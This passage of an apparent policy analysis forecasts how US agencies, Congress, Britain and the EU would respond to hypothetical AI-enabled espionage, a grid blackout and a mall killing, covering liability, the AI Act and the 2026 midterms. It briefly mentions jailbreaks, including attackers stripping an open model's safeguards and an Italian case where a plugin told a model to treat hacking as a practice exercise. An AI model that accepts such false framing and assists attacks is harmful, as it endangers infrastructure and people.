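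The security agencies would probably seek help from closed developers and security companies, and Congress would try to restrict Chinese models. The first prediction rests partly on the response to Artex and the second on the committees' report. Uko (2026) points out in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that a full ban would be nearly impossible to enforce on models that people can download. The overall prediction would be wrong if officials put the same new limits on closed developers or asked the open-weight developer to lead the response.

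Courts would matter least here. An American judge has little power over a company in China. An American open-weight developer could argue that the attackers removed its model's safeguards and that publishing weights is protected speech. This conclusion rests on reasoning alone, and a judgment holding a developer liable for what strangers did with a modified copy of its model would show it to be wrong.

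### Britain and the European Union

The American government can hire a developer, share secrets with it, sue it and take its model off the market. Britain and the EU have only some of these options.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers and can't fine them. Apart from Google DeepMind, which is based in London, the leading developers are abroad. After the espionage or the blackout, British officials would probably ask for earlier access and more joint testing, since threats would achieve little. That would be closer to partnership than what the US government might do, but the US government can interrupt it, as it did when the institute's staff lost access to Fable 5.

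The European Commission is in almost the opposite position. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand information about the most capable models, evaluate them, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission has no intelligence agency, and the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. It can therefore punish a developer more easily than it can form a security partnership with one, while a French or German spy agency could form a partnership more easily than it could punish a developer.

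The law would affect the three attacks differently:

- Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents, but the definition centers on deaths, serious harm and disrupted infrastructure. The stolen designs might not count.
- After the mall killing, families in Europe could use a revised law on defective products, which covers software put on the market after December 9, 2026. An attacker's part in the harm doesn't reduce the maker's liability under this law, though the families would still have to show that the chatbot was defective.
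- The AI Act's exemptions for open models don't cover the most powerful ones, so the Commission could fine the developer of the model used against the grid. Collecting from a company with no business in Europe would be harder.

These predictions rest on the text of the laws, because the Commission has been able to fine developers only since August 2026. European governments responded more mildly to AI hacking tools that autumn. Germany, Italy and Switzerland issued warnings, according to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026). Italy found attackers using a DeepSeek tool with a plugin that instructed the model to treat hacking as a practice exercise, much like the hospital attackers' false story. The Italian agency focused on how the attacks worked, and Otto mentions no penalty for the developer.

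### After the midterms

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. When they take over in January, they will control the committees and their subpoena power, according to *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy). They will also be able to bargain over spending and block the president's nominees, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026).

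The agencies will still act first after an attack. The NSA can call a developer that night and the Commerce Department can send a letter the next day, while a new law takes months. But Congress will have more power to find out afterwards what the agencies did, which would make a partnership harder to keep secret. After the espionage, for example, a Democratic committee might ask whether the NSA had reviewed the model and missed the jailbreak. The developer could be caught between a subpoena and Trump's order that contractors involve the White House when Congress asks about their dealings with it.

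New laws are less certain. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expected Congress to pass a bill early in 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. Democrats then looked likely to hold up to 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. With 56 senators, they would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Trump also keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, and Democrats would be far short of the 67 senators and 290 representatives needed to override it. Hashim thinks Trump might sign such a bill. Haven (2026), in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures*, is warier, because both parties have a long record of giving in to the technology industry.

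An attack could change those numbers, depending on the kind of attack. The mall killing would help Democrats most, because several Republicans already want developers to pay for harm. Hashim even thinks strict liability is possible. A developer would then have to pay for damage even if nobody proved it was careless, which would make the Ohio families' case much easier.

The blackout would probably change less, because the parties already agree on much of the response. In November, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the White House for a national effort against AI-enabled attacks, according to *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026). *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026) reports that another Republican, Senator Todd Young, had already warned about attacks on hospitals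 and power grids.

The election might help a developer that the administration dislikes. Democrats such as Senator Warner have criticized the administration's treatment of Anthropic, so if officials used an attack to punish the company again, a Democratic committee might investigate them as well as the company. This is a guess about motives, and it would probably be wrong if an attack killed many Americans.
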